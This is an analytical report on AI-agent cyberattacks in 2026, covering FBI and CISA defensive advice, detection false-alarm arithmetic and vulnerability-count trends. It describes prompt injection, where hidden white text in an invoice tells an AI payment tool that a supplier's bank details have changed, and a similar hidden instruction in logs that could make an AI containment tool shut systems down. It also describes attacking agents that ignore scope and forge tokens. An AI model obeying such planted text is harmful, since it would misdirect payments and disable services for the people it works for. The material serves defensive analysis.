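Logs rarely prove that an attacker used an AI agent. Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator* compares the company's records of the ConnectWise attack with Microsoft's conclusion that an AI agent drove it. Huntress found its records "consistent with" that conclusion and described the activity as scripted tools steered by a person. An attacker with good scripts and no AI might have left similar records. The strongest evidence of AI in the South Korean and Vapor Panda campaigns came from the attackers' own servers, which victims normally can't see.

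Trent suggests looking for the large amounts of text that agents send to language models. This could work if an attacker runs agents inside the victim's network or uses the victim's stolen AI keys. Otherwise the text goes from the attacker's server to the AI company, and the victim has no record of it.

A defender trying to stop an attack doesn't need to know whether AI was involved, because they have to revoke a stolen password either way. Knowing matters more to researchers measuring how common AI attacks are. If investigators label every fast attack as AI, they will overcount AI attacks.

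### The gap in MITRE's catalogue

Defenders use ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods, to compare incidents and to check which methods their security systems can detect. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) used it to classify the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched all 13,873 observations to existing entries, but found no entry for an AI that runs a whole attack on its own, decides in real time to change its approach, or carries out actions without human involvement.

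The most dangerous attacker did not stand out by its techniques alone. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk. A list of these techniques would not have shown that the group's AI agents could move from one stage of an attack to the next on their own.

The study is limited to accounts that Anthropic caught and knew enough about to classify, and it uses a risk score that Anthropic devised itself. The missing entries mainly make it harder for organisations to record and share what is new about these attacks, but they don't prevent anyone from detecting one.

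MITRE has filled at least part of the gap since version 18 of the catalogue, which Anthropic used. The April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) introduced version 19, whose main change for company networks was splitting the category for avoiding detection in two. Version 20 followed on 13 October, and the October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) announced "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" and an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

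The number of techniques for company networks rose from 222 to 227 between the two versions, so the AI additions are probably few. MITRE's summary of the release doesn't mention orchestration, in which an AI runs a whole attack. Anthropic said in June that it was discussing such changes with MITRE, but there is no clear sign yet that the catalogue has an entry for orchestration. In November, a month after version 20 came out, the FBI assigned codes to ARTEX's scanning, break-ins and movement between machines. These codes all describe methods that human intruders also use.

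### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detection rule can produce mostly false alarms, because hostile traffic is rare. Suppose a large organisation receives traffic from 100,000 sources a day, of which 10 are hostile. Its rule for flagging bursts of requests catches 90% of the hostile sources and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. Each day, the rule would flag 9 hostile sources and about 500 harmless ones.

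The rule catches 9 of the 10 hostile sources. It also flags about 500 (0.5%) of the 99,990 harmless ones. Of the 509 alerts, fewer than 2% point to a hostile source. If an analyst spends five minutes on each, the day's alerts take more than 42 hours of work, or the full working day of at least five people. The organisation will probably start to ignore some alerts, or raise the threshold and miss more attacks.

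The organisation could wait for a second signal before it alerts anyone, such as a login from an unfamiliar machine. Suppose 80% of hostile sources and 1% of harmless ones show this signal, and that within each group it is equally common whether or not the first rule flagged the source. The combined rule then catches about 7 hostile sources and wrongly flags about 5 harmless ones.

| Rule | Hostile sources flagged | Harmless sources flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
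|---|---|---|---|
| Burst of requests | 9 | 500 | 1.8% |
| Burst and unfamiliar login, independent | 7.2 | 5 | 59% |
| Burst and unfamiliar login, related | 7.2 | 100 | 6.7% |

An analyst could now check every alert in about an hour, but the organisation would miss roughly three hostile sources a day instead of one. It could reduce this risk by still recording single signals and reviewing them when there is time.

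The last row of the table shows why the two signals need to be independent. An authorised tester may send bursts of requests and also log in from a new machine, producing both signals. If this is true of 20% of the harmless sources that the first rule flags, 100 false alarms remain. The FBI recommends automated security testing, so organisations that follow its advice will create some of this traffic themselves. They can remove many of the false alarms by keeping a list of approved tests, as long as they identify testers by agreed addresses and times rather than user agents.

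Rules that count requests from each source can also miss password guessing done through proxies, which are computers that pass on traffic and hide where it came from. The FBI found scripts for this on attackers' servers. If each proxy makes only one guess, no single source looks unusual, so the organisation has to count failed logins for each account or across the whole login system.

### Noisy but hard to stop

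AI agents generate a lot of detectable activity because the attacker loses little when one fails. A careful human intruder avoids anything that might set off an alarm, since discovery could waste weeks of work. An attacker whose agents are working on many targets may not mind being discovered at one of them.

But the noise comes mostly from failed attempts. The step that succeeds may be a single login with a valid password, which looks ordinary and is easy to overlook among hundreds of alerts. Agents may also avoid the most closely monitored computers, as they did in the Vapor Panda campaign.

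The alarm also has to reach someone who can act on it. Suppose an agent starts to attack the wholesaler at noon and sets off an alarm at 12:10. The alert waits in a queue for an hour and a half. An analyst then takes half an hour to rule out a test and another 40 minutes to reach a manager who can approve disconnecting the portal, which makes it 2:50 p.m. In the fastest intrusions that the FBI described, the attackers had privileged access in under three hours, so the wholesaler may already be too late.

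Blocking the address that set off the alarm would take less time, but the agent may return from another address within minutes. If the agent has found a password, the wholesaler also has to revoke it and look for any others the agent has used. Cisco Talos warns that the speed of these frameworks can make it "impossible for human operators to identify, assess and react in time". The wholesaler would benefit more from deciding faster how to respond to an alarm than from better detection.

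## How the FBI's recommended defences work

The FBI's December PSA, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), makes six main recommendations. One is to decide beforehand what an organisation's computers may do without human approval, which can save time during an attack. The others are to put fewer systems on the internet, fix flaws that give attackers a route to important systems, give programs credentials that soon expire, require human approval for some actions by AI tools, and test networks automatically.

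"No defense stops every intrusion," Brett Leatherman of the FBI's Cyber Division said in a video for Countershift, a 90-day awareness campaign that began on 30 November. Otto (2026) reports in *FBI’s Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers’ use of AI tools* that one aim of the campaign is to help organisations contain an intrusion without interrupting essential services.

### Fewer systems on the internet

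The FBI advises organisations to list everything they have on the internet, including applications that individual departments set up, and to remove what they don't need. It also recommends that only trusted networks be able to reach the pages that control cloud accounts, network equipment and backups.

Taking a system off the public internet interrupts an attack at the scanning stage. If the medical wholesaler's suppliers could reach the portal only through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that requires a login, an agent scanning the internet would not find the old file-sharing program. The wholesaler would also avoid many attacks that don't involve AI. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) estimates that even an empty web server would probably receive hundreds of thousands of automated hacking attempts a day.

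The main drawbacks are the work of finding all the systems and the inconvenience to people who use them. Every supplier would have to install the VPN software, and some would need help. The measure can't protect a system that has to be public, such as the online shop. It also fails if the attacker has a supplier's VPN login, and the FBI found that attackers had used stolen VPN configurations with ARTEX.

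### Which flaws to repair first

Most organisations can't repair every vulnerability they know about. According to a Verizon report cited by Tenable, which sells software for managing vulnerabilities, organisations fully repaired a smaller share of vulnerabilities in 2025 than in 2024, when they repaired 38%. Many organisations choose what to repair using a severity score, usually from 0 to 10, that rates each vulnerability in isolation.

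The FBI warns that AI agents quickly combine several minor mistakes to gain administrator control. It therefore recommends fixing the flaws that lead to critical systems "rather than simply working down generic severity lists".

Suppose a scan of the wholesaler's network finds four flaws, with these invented scores:

| Flaw | Severity | What an intruder gains |
|---|---|---|
| The portal's error page shows the names of internal folders | 3.1 | The location of an old settings file |
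| Anyone can download files from one of those folders | 3.7 | The backup account's password |
| The backup account can reset other accounts' passwords | 2.9 | An administrator account |
| A program on a test computer gives full control to anyone who connects | 9.8 | One computer with no stored passwords and no connection to the rest of the network |

An agent could trigger the error page, download the settings file and log in as the backup account through the page employees use to work from home. It could then reset an administrator's password. Together, these three flaws, all with scores below 4, would give it control of the network. A team that fixed the flaws in order of severity would start with the 9.8 flaw, which is on a test computer that gives no access to the rest of the network, and might not get to the other three for months.

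Fixing any one of the three would break this path, but the third is the best choice. If an employee's laptop also contains the backup password, an agent that gets into the laptop can reach the administrator account without using the portal. Removing the backup account's power to reset passwords closes both paths and might take ten minutes. It wouldn't protect the customer records, though, because the backup account could still read them.

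Finding these paths takes skill, and they change whenever an employee gets a new permission or a server moves. Severity still matters, because the 9.8 flaw becomes urgent if a colleague connects the test computer to the office network to print labels.

CISA has a simpler method. In June, CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to repair high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and defer lower-risk ones. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* lists the four questions that determine the deadline:

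- Can people outside the organisation reach the system?
- Is the vulnerability in CISA's catalogue of those that attackers are known to have exploited?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the exploit?
- Does the exploit give partial or total control of the system?

The deadlines range from 3 to 60 days, and some flaws can wait until the system's next major upgrade. An organisation can answer these questions without mapping its whole network, and the answers would correctly give the isolated test computer a lower priority. But the questions cover one vulnerability at a time. The backup account's excessive permission has no CVE number, so it would not appear in the catalogue, and the method could miss the most important flaw in this example.

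Neither method removes the need to patch quickly, because attackers may turn a new patch into an exploit within hours. *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries* (Starks, 2026) reported in September that the FBI was urging organisations to replace quarterly updates with continuous patching based on risk.

### Automatic containment

The FBI recommends automating basic containment, such as revoking stolen credentials and isolating affected machines, and having staff review it afterwards. CISA's advice differs slightly in that organisations should designate people to carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions".

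In a hypothetical example of what each approach can achieve, an attacker needs 180 minutes to gain privileged access, in line with the FBI's three-hour figure, and sets off an alert at minute 20. The alert waits 60 minutes in a queue, an analyst studies it for 45 minutes, and a manager takes another 60 to approve a response.

| Event | Ordinary process | Preapproved action | Automatic revocation |
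|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Minute 20 | Minute 20 | Minute 20 |
| Analyst starts work | Minute 80 | Minute 80 | After containment |
| Analyst reaches a conclusion | Minute 125 | Minute 125 | After containment |
| Manager approves | Minute 185 | Not needed | Not needed |
| Containment | Minute 185 | Minute 125 | Minute 21 |
| Margin before minute 180 | 5 minutes too late | 55 minutes | 159 minutes |

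CISA's approach can stop this attacker but would be too slow for one who needed only two hours. It also depends on an analyst being at work. If the alert arrives at 2 a.m. and the first analyst starts at 8 a.m., only the automatic response will be in time.

Automatic revocation can still fail. It removes only the credentials the rule covers, so an agent that found a second password at minute 15 may continue with that one. If the agent's first 170 minutes look like normal activity, the rule has almost no time left to help. Containment at minute 185 is still better than none, because an attacker with administrator access may not have copied any data yet.

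The hour spent waiting for approval is a problem of authority rather than technology. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) quotes a maxim in the agency's *One does not simply defend agentically* that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are "political". The wholesaler can decide before an attack whether an analyst may disconnect the order system on a busy afternoon.

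Faster containment doesn't necessarily require AI, either. MalwareTech argues against "fight AI with AI" and notes that the WannaCry ransomware spread by itself to an estimated 3 to 16 million computers long before AI agents existed. The wholesaler could use a fixed rule that disables the backup account if it logs in from any machine except the backup server.

Acting quickly can destroy evidence, however. In its guidance on the June order, CISA tells agencies to coordinate containment with evidence collection, so that they don't lose evidence or alert the attacker too early. Inside Privacy reports that agencies should begin containment 6 to 24 hours after CISA adds a serious vulnerability to its catalogue. That schedule is for checking systems for the listed flaw, not for responding to a live alarm, but the concern about evidence applies to both. Switching off a computer erases its memory.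 Disconnecting it from the network and leaving it on usually stops the attack from spreading without losing that evidence.

### What a false alarm costs

Hospitals buy supplies through the wholesaler's order system. Suppose a rule isolates this system whenever an administrator logs in from an unfamiliar machine. A technician logs in from a new laptop, which triggers the rule and takes the system offline for four hours. If each hour costs the wholesaler $5,000, the false alarm costs $20,000. Two a month would cost $480,000 a year.

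Suppose also that a successful attack on the order system costs $1 million and happens once every five years on average without automatic containment. The expected loss is then $200,000 a year. Even if full isolation prevented every attack, the false alarms would cost more than twice that.

The wholesaler could instead end the suspicious administrator session and block the server's connections to unfamiliar addresses, while hospitals keep placing orders. A false alarm would cost perhaps $500 of staff time. This partial response might stop only 70% of the attacks, but it would still be the better choice.

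| Automatic response | Yearly cost of false alarms | Yearly attack losses avoided | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full isolation | $480,000 | $200,000 | $280,000 loss |
| Partial containment | $12,000 | $140,000 | $128,000 gain |

With these figures, full isolation is better only if there are three or fewer false alarms a year. Few detection rules are that accurate, because harmless activity is much more common than attacks. The calculation also leaves out the harm to patients if a hospital can't order what it needs.

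The right response therefore depends on the machine. Isolating one employee's laptop by mistake is a nuisance, so a rule can do that automatically, but a person should probably still decide whether to shut down the whole order system. Automatic actions should also be easy to undo. Staff can restore a disabled account in a minute but may never recover a deleted one.

An attacker who learns about the rules could set off false alarms to shut the wholesaler down. A rule could also isolate the backup server just when the wholesaler needs it to restore other machines. Otto lists outages that disable recovery systems as one of the six developments that the Countershift campaign covers. Testing containment actions beforehand, as CISA advises, would help find such mistakes.

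### Machine credentials that expire

Programs, like people, need credentials to log in. The wholesaler's backup program logs in every night with a password that nobody has changed for years. The FBI warns that attackers take over such accounts because their activity then blends into normal business. It recommends replacing permanent machine credentials with short-lived tokens that allow only a specific task.

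Short-lived credentials help after an attacker has got in, because stolen ones are less useful for moving further or coming back later. Suppose a backup program receives a new token each night that expires after an hour. An agent that finds the token the next afternoon can't use it. A permanent password would work during all 8,760 hours of the year, but the tokens work during only 365 of them, or about 4%.

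The protection is much weaker against an agent that stays on the machine, which can wait for the next token. The wholesaler can also narrow the token's permissions so that it can't reset passwords, but a backup program has to read nearly everything, so a thief with a valid token could still copy the customer records.

Token expiry also doesn't help against an attacker who has the signing key and can forge new tokens. ARTEX's agents did this to one victim.

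Replacing permanent passwords with tokens can take a lot of work. Staff have to find every program that contains a permanent password, and some old programs accept nothing else. If the service that issues tokens breaks down, the nightly backups will stop, perhaps without anyone noticing.

CISA recommends narrow permissions but doesn't mention short lifetimes in its alert. It also recommends multifactor authentication that resists phishing, such as a physical security key that an employee must touch to log in. That protects people's accounts well, but it doesn't work for a backup program that logs in with nobody there to touch the key.

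### Human approval for AI tools

The FBI also warns about the AI tools that organisations use themselves. Suppose the wholesaler has a tool that reads suppliers' invoices and prepares payments. An attacker sends an invoice with a line of white text on a white background, saying that the supplier's bank details have changed. A person wouldn't see the line, but the tool's language model receives it with the rest of the invoice and may treat it as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

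The FBI recommends that tools which read untrusted outside material be "architecturally barred" from making payments or changing records or system settings without human approval. In practice, the tool should have no permission to make a payment by itself. Telling it to ask first is not enough, because a hidden instruction might override that rule.

Human approval interrupts the attack at its last step, when the tool would act on the hidden instruction. If the wholesaler receives 200 invoices a day and each takes a minute to approve, someone will spend more than three hours a day on approvals. That person may soon start to click "approve" without reading. Highlighting any payment to a new bank account would help, as would showing the details from the wholesaler's own records, because the hidden text could also have affected the AI tool's summary.

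The three actions the FBI names don't include sending messages. A tool that can't pay anyone might still be tricked into e-mailing confidential prices to an attacker, so the wholesaler should also restrict the tool's ability to send messages.

International guidance on AI agents similarly warns that problems are harder to notice when agents act faster than people can review their actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. An NCSC blog on the guidance, reposted by New Business, advises organisations to start small and use agents only for low-risk tasks.

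This recommendation could conflict with automatic containment. An AI tool that reads security logs is reading outside material, because attackers write some of the text in those logs, including the user agents. If the tool can also isolate machines, a hidden instruction in a web request might cause it to shut down the order system or ignore an attack. A fixed rule that counts failed logins doesn't have this problem. The wholesaler could let an AI tool recommend containment and have fixed rules or people carry it out.

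### Automated testing

Organisations often hire penetration testers once or twice a year. The FBI argues that these tests measure only how well a network resists attacks at human speed. It recommends automated testing to find routes to administrator access before attackers do. Such testing could have revealed the path through the wholesaler's backup account, although it doesn't interrupt an attack directly.

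According to a guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, programs such as Metasploit caused fears in the 2000s similar to those about AI tools now, then became part of many organisations' own security testing. The ARTEMIS framework's success compared with human professionals is a reason to expect that defenders will adopt some AI tools too.

But finding a flaw is useful only if someone repairs it. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI managing the increasing risks from vulnerabilities* advises organisations to make sure they can filter out false positives, decide what to repair first and deal with root causes. A wholesaler with one technician and 50 known flaws still to repair would gain little from a list of 500 more. NCSC New Zealand also warns that sensitive information, such as source code, may go to the vendor.

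Automated tests can also cause damage. An agent that ignores the agreed scope, as ARTEX's agents can, might attack a supplier by mistake. Testing on a copy of the network is safer, but the copy may lack the forgotten accounts and permissions that make a real attack possible. Tests on the real network can also trigger automatic containment. The wholesaler could exempt the testing machine from containment, but an attacker who took over that machine would then be exempt too.

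### How CISA's advice compares

The FBI and CISA agree on most of the basics.

| Subject | FBI | CISA |
|---|---|---|
| Internet-facing systems | List them all, remove or restrict them | Limit them, or add other protections |
| Repairs | Flaws on paths to critical systems first | Highest-risk vulnerabilities first |
| Containment | Automatic, with review afterwards | Designated people, with preapproved actions |
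| Machine credentials | Short-lived and narrow | Narrow |
| The organisation's own AI tools | Human approval for sensitive actions | Not covered in the alert |
| Testing | Automated testing of networks | Rehearsal of response plans |

The most important difference between the two agencies' advice is over containment, but an organisation can follow both. It could automate small, reversible actions and authorise designated staff to take the rest without waiting for a manager.

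CISA also recommends dividing networks into separate parts, so that an intruder who takes over one can't easily reach the others. It advises organisations to watch for unusual outgoing traffic. It also advises them to keep their logs on a separate, protected system, because an agent that gains administrator rights could otherwise delete the evidence of what it did.

### Evidence that these measures work

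The best evidence is for ordinary protections. Security software blocked agents that tried to reach domain controllers, login barriers stopped the DeepSeek agent that Unit 42 studied, and lockouts stopped most of Storm-0940's login attempts against ConnectWise customers. All three cases were real attacks, and the second and third come from sources other than the FBI.

Britain's NCSC has reached a similar conclusion from incidents reported to it. Martin (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The NCSC thinks established security practices still work, but organisations that neglect them now have less room for error. This supports removing exposed systems and repairing known flaws more than it supports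 automatic containment.

Examples of blocked attacks aren't enough to establish how much a defence helps, because organisations with good security software are probably careful in other ways too. A better test would compare similar organisations with and without automatic containment, counting both the attacks it stopped and the systems it isolated by mistake. The FBI gave no such figures with its recommendation. The timeline is a good reason to think automatic containment can help, but it isn't enough to estimate how often.

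### Organisations with few staff or old systems

A small organisation could reasonably object that it can't do all of this. Jones (2026), in *FBI rolls out Countershift program in response to surge in AI-enabled attacks*, writes that attackers now move too fast for most security teams to block them, and many small companies have no security team. Large budgets don't guarantee safety either. Otto connects ARTEX to recent breaches at the CIA, the US Treasury and the College Board, an American education non-profit.

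Automatic containment may help small organisations most, because they have nobody watching alerts at night. For the same reason, a false alarm at 2 a.m. could keep an order system offline until morning. These organisations should probably start with actions that do little harm if triggered by mistake, such as ending one account's sessions.

An organisation with one technician would do better to remove exposed systems before mapping attack paths. Taking an unused portal offline may take only an afternoon, and the portal won't need patches or monitoring afterwards. ThreatRoundup also puts this first in its advice, beginning with administrators' login pages. The organisation could also hire an outside company, but that company would need access to the network, and the ConnectWise case shows how attackers can use a supplier's access to reach its customers.

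Old systems are harder to protect. *Cyber chief*, from Britain's NCSC, blames some of the problem on past decisions to save money, warning that "tech on the cheap" has left organisations exposed to longstanding weaknesses. Repair work may also grow. The Record quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, on a coming "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI finds flaws that had gone unnoticed for years.

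If an organisation can't patch a system soon, CISA advises it to consider removing the system or adding other protections. Suppose the wholesaler's warehouse runs on a program whose maker went out of business. The wholesaler could move the program to a separate part of the network and allow connections from only two computers. This would cost far less than a new warehouse system, but an intruder who took over either computer could still exploit the program's flaws.

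## The reported 142% rise in AI-related vulnerabilities

How much repair work defenders face depends partly on how many software flaws people find, and that number has grown quickly in 2026. One reported figure is that "AI-related vulnerabilities" rose by 142% during the year. No publisher of this figure has been found in coverage of Google's warning, in English or other languages, or among vulnerability databases, security companies and bug-bounty platforms, which pay outside researchers for reporting flaws.

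There is no evidence that the 142% figure came from the FBI or Google, so it would be wrong to attribute it to either. Readers could easily do so, because journalists often covered the two organisations' warnings together. Stevenson (2026), in *Google says Russian AI bots carried out first fully automatic cyberattack*, quotes both organisations but does not give the figure.

### What a 142% rise would mean

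A 142% rise means 2.42 times as many vulnerabilities as before, because the increase is added to the original 100%. For example, 1,000 vulnerabilities would become 2,420.

Without the starting number, the 142% figure doesn't show how many vulnerabilities were added. A rise from 50 to 121 would be 142%, and so would a rise from 10,000 to 24,200.

The size of the increase also depends on which periods are compared. "During 2026" could mean a comparison of January with a later month, of all of 2025 with part of 2026, or of the same months in both years. Cyber Daily (2026) reported 194 CVEs in Google's Chrome browser in all of 2025 and 378 in 2026 by mid-May. The second total is 95% higher, but it covers only four and a half months, so the monthly rate rose by about 420%. VulnCheck, which tracks vulnerabilities, put the increase in Chrome's disclosures at 563%. It probably compared different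 periods, and all three percentages can be correct.

### Three meanings of "AI-related"

An "AI-related vulnerability" could be a flaw in an AI product, a flaw that someone found with AI, or a flaw that attackers exploit with AI.

If the medical wholesaler's invoice-reading tool let strangers download its files, that would be a flaw in an AI product, even if a person found it by hand and nobody ever attacked it. The missing login check in the wholesaler's file-sharing program is not a flaw in an AI product, because the program contains no AI. If a researcher used a language model to find it, it would be a flaw found with AI. If exploit_agent then used it to get into the supplier portal, it would also be a flaw exploited with AI.

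A single flaw can belong to more than one of the three kinds. CVE-2026-33017, for example, is a flaw in an AI product, Langflow, and the DeepSeek agent that Unit 42 studied tried to exploit it. Anyone adding up all three kinds would need to count it only once.

Flaws in AI products are the easiest to count because CVE records list the affected product, although someone still has to decide which products qualify as AI. Flaws found with AI are harder to count because CVE records have no standard way to note that AI was involved, and the finder may not mention it. Flaws exploited with AI are the hardest to count because a victim's logs rarely contain proof that the attacker used an agent. If a careful researcher produced the 142% figure, it was most likely based on a count of flaws in AI products.

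Headlines can blur the difference between flaws found by AI and flaws in general. Claims Journal's *AI Finding Twice as Many Cyber Flaws in 2026* (2026) has a title about the first, but its opening sentence seems to be about flaws in popular technology products in general, which in July were on pace to roughly double the 2025 total.

### Google's counts for 2026

The most useful public data come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), a study dated 30 September that covers January 2025 to August 2026. Monthly disclosures of all kinds of vulnerabilities rose 113%, from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026). Many of these vulnerabilities have no connection to AI.

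August's total was not an outlier, since July's was also above 10,000. Still, Greig reported that many of the year's disclosures came from a handful of companies, including Oracle and the router maker Totolink, so one large batch could inflate a month's total and make a comparison of two months misleading.

Disclosures were already increasing before 2026. Greig cites CISA's finding that yearly CVE submissions to the US National Vulnerability Database rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, or about 29% a year. Submissions in the first three months of 2026 were a third higher than a year earlier, only slightly above that trend, so most of the acceleration seems to have come after March.

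The rise surprised professional forecasters. FIRST, an international association of security teams, raised its 2026 forecast to about 66,000 CVEs mid-year. By late September the year's total had passed 67,000, and experts projected 96,000 by the end of December. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) attributes the increase to AI-assisted discovery and to changes in how organisations report flaws.

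Google also counted 141 vulnerabilities that attackers exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The totals differ by only 11%, but the monthly average rose from 10.6 to 17.6, or about 67%. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) gives rounded averages of 10.5 and 18, which would be a rise of 71%. However, the article's subheading puts the growth at "almost 100%".

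Zero-days account for less than half of this growth. Attackers exploited an average of 8 a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026, a rise of about 38%. *Google Issues Ominous Warning* (Kidwai, 2026) makes the increase look much larger by comparing the 2025 average with August 2026 alone, when attackers exploited more than 20. August was unusually bad, so it is a poor guide to the year.

The most worrying change is that a larger share of the flaws attackers exploit are high-risk. Google rates a flaw as high-risk if exploiting it has a notable, direct effect on security and faces no major obstacle. Attackers exploited 28 high-risk flaws and 99 others in 2025, and 75 high-risk flaws and 66 others in the first eight months of 2026.

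| Exploited vulnerabilities per month | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 2.3 | 9.4 |
| All others | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Total | 10.6 | 17.6 |

High-risk flaws thus account for the whole increase. One reason may be that attackers had more of them to choose from. Woollacott reports that disclosures of these flaws rose 167%, from 131 in January to 350 in August. Google attributes the increase to attackers turning high-risk flaws into working exploits faster, possibly with the help of language models.

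### Why disclosures are not attacks

A disclosed vulnerability may never be used in an attack. Markovic reports that Google saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. This share will probably grow somewhat, because attackers have had little time to exploit the vulnerabilities from July and August. Google also can't see every attack, so the true share may be higher. Even if it were ten times as high, attackers would have left more than 97% of the vulnerabilities unexploited.

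Google's total of 141 exploited vulnerabilities doesn't measure the number of attacks either, because it counts each vulnerability once, however many times attackers use it. One of the 141 is CVE-2026-1731, a flaw in remote-access software from the security company BeyondTrust that let people run commands on a system without logging in. Google saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days of disclosure and five more groups within a week. Some of them stole data, and some installed programs that use the victim's computers to generate cryptocurrency.

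Other attacks don't add to the total because they rely on stolen credentials, as in the ConnectWise case, or on mistakes in a company's own website. The FBI's main concern about scale is that a small group could use AI agents to attack many more organisations, which could happen without any rise in the number of known vulnerabilities.

Google's count is also hard to reconcile with the claim by Adam Marre of Arctic Wolf that attackers had found "orders of magnitude" more vulnerabilities in 2026. Taken literally, that means at least a hundredfold increase, whereas the monthly number of exploited flaws rose by 67%. Attackers may know about many flaws that nobody has yet seen them use, but no public count of those exists.

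VulnCheck has estimated that attackers go on to use about 1% of the flaws that researchers found with AI. Poireault (2026) reported the estimate in July in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*. Darth Sahara (2026) gives a more exact figure of 1.3% in *ИИ выявляет в два раза больше уязвимостей в ПО*, an article on a Russian technology site.

One per cent is more than four times Google's figure for all vulnerabilities. The difference doesn't necessarily mean attackers prefer flaws that AI found, because VulnCheck may accept weaker evidence of exploitation than Google does. Researchers may also be more likely to mention AI when it has found an important flaw, which attackers are more likely to use.

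A VulnCheck researcher concluded that AI was, for now, helping people find vulnerabilities more than it was helping attackers exploit them. The 1% figure is only indirect evidence for this, because it covers flaws that researchers found with AI, whether or not the attackers also used AI. It also leaves out attacks in which an AI agent exploited a flaw that a person had found.

### How more searching raises the count

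Flaws can go unnoticed in software for years, so when people search harder, the number of disclosures rises even if the software has not gotten worse.

Cyber Daily reported that Mozilla released 61 security fixes for its Firefox browser in February 2026, 76 in March and 423 in April. Mozilla attributed the jump to its work with Anthropic, which had given it access to the AI model Mythos Preview under a programme called Project Glasswing. Most of the flaws had presumably been there for some time, so the jump doesn't mean that Firefox suddenly became more dangerous.

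VulnCheck suspected that AI tools also caused the rise in Chrome's disclosures, since Google takes part in the same programme. It had not seen confirmation of which tools Google used.

The number of reported vulnerabilities can rise while software gets safer. Suppose a program contains 200 undiscovered flaws, and researchers find 10 of them by hand one year and 60 with AI the next. The yearly count has risen by 500%, but the number of undiscovered flaws has fallen from 190 to 130. Customers who install the fixes are better off, but those who don't may be worse off, because attackers can learn about the flaws from the patches.

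In its ninth annual report, the bug-bounty platform HackerOne found a 210% increase in reports of AI vulnerabilities and a 270% increase in the number of programmes that included AI, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. If both percentages cover the same period, there were 3.1 times as many reports from 3.7 times as many programmes, so the average programme received about 16% fewer. The total rose because more companies had invited researchers to test their AI systems.

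Changes in record-keeping can have a similar effect. Suppose researchers use AI to find 1,000 flaws in each of two years, but mention AI in 20% of their reports in the first year and 40% in the second. The recorded number doubles from 200 to 400, although the number of flaws found with AI hasn't changed. Google thinks public data also undercount AI's discoveries because cloud companies often fix flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE number.

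Software may also be getting worse. Companies are producing more code, partly with AI, and more code usually contains more mistakes. Researchers can't separate this effect from that of changing search methods using the total number of CVEs alone, but they could do so by applying the same search method to older and newer versions of the same programs.

According to Markovic, half of the flaws that Google thought AI had probably discovered allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on the victim's machine, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google rated 58% of the flaws attributed to AI as medium-risk and 39% as low-risk. It rated 28% of the others as medium-risk and 69% as low-risk.

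This leaves about 3% of each group above medium risk, so the flaws AI finds are more serious on average but no more likely to be among the worst. Google thinks the difference in average severity is largely because researchers tend to use AI agents on important systems and on the barriers that protect administrator privileges, where a flaw is more likely to matter.

### Flaws in AI products

Flaws in AI software are probably the closest match for the phrase "AI-related vulnerabilities", and several companies have counted them. Google found 2,076 between January 2025 and August 2026, of which more than 1,500 date from 2026 and fewer than 576 from 2025. The 2026 total is at least 160% higher than the 2025 total, and the monthly average almost quadrupled.

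About half of the 2026 flaws were in programs for coordinating AI agents, such as Langflow and Flowise. Another 212 were in software that runs language models and handles requests to them. Nearly a quarter of those came from either an interface that required no login or a mistake that let outsiders send requests through the server, possibly to machines behind the company's firewall.

Kaspersky (2026), a Russian security company, found a much faster rise. It recorded 935 vulnerabilities in AI services in the second quarter of 2026, ten times as many as in the last quarter of 2025. That 900% increase took place over two quarters, so it isn't a yearly growth rate.

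Kaspersky classed 119 of the 935 vulnerabilities as critical, almost five times as many as at the end of 2025. The total grew tenfold, so the critical share fell from roughly 26% to 13%, which means the typical new flaw was less serious. Kaspersky counted flaws in plugins as well as in language models and AI tools, according to a chart caption reproduced in EngineerIT's *The number of vulnerabilities within AI services surged tenfold*. Plugins are small add-on programs, and many come from developers with little security experience, so they could account for much of the growth.

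Counts of AI-related vulnerabilities depend heavily on which products a company includes. Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* counts 2,130 AI-related CVEs in 2025, almost four times as many as Google found for the same year. That was 34.6% more than the year before, which implies about 1,580 in 2024. But the security company Wallarm found only 439 for 2024, according to Security Magazine's *Report finds 1,025% rise in AI vulnerabilities, many tied to APIs* (2025).

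Wallarm's 1,025% increase started from a base of only about 39 flaws, so it is less alarming than it looks beside Trend Micro's 34.6%. Wallarm also linked 99% of the flaws to APIs, but it sells API security and may have looked mainly for flaws of that kind.

| Research by | What it counts | Earlier count | Later count | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | All disclosures | 5,045 (January 2026) | 10,740 (August 2026) | 113% |
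| Google | High-risk disclosures | 131 (January 2026) | 350 (August 2026) | 167% |
| Google | Exploited flaws, monthly average | 10.6 (2025) | 17.6 (January–August 2026) | 67% |
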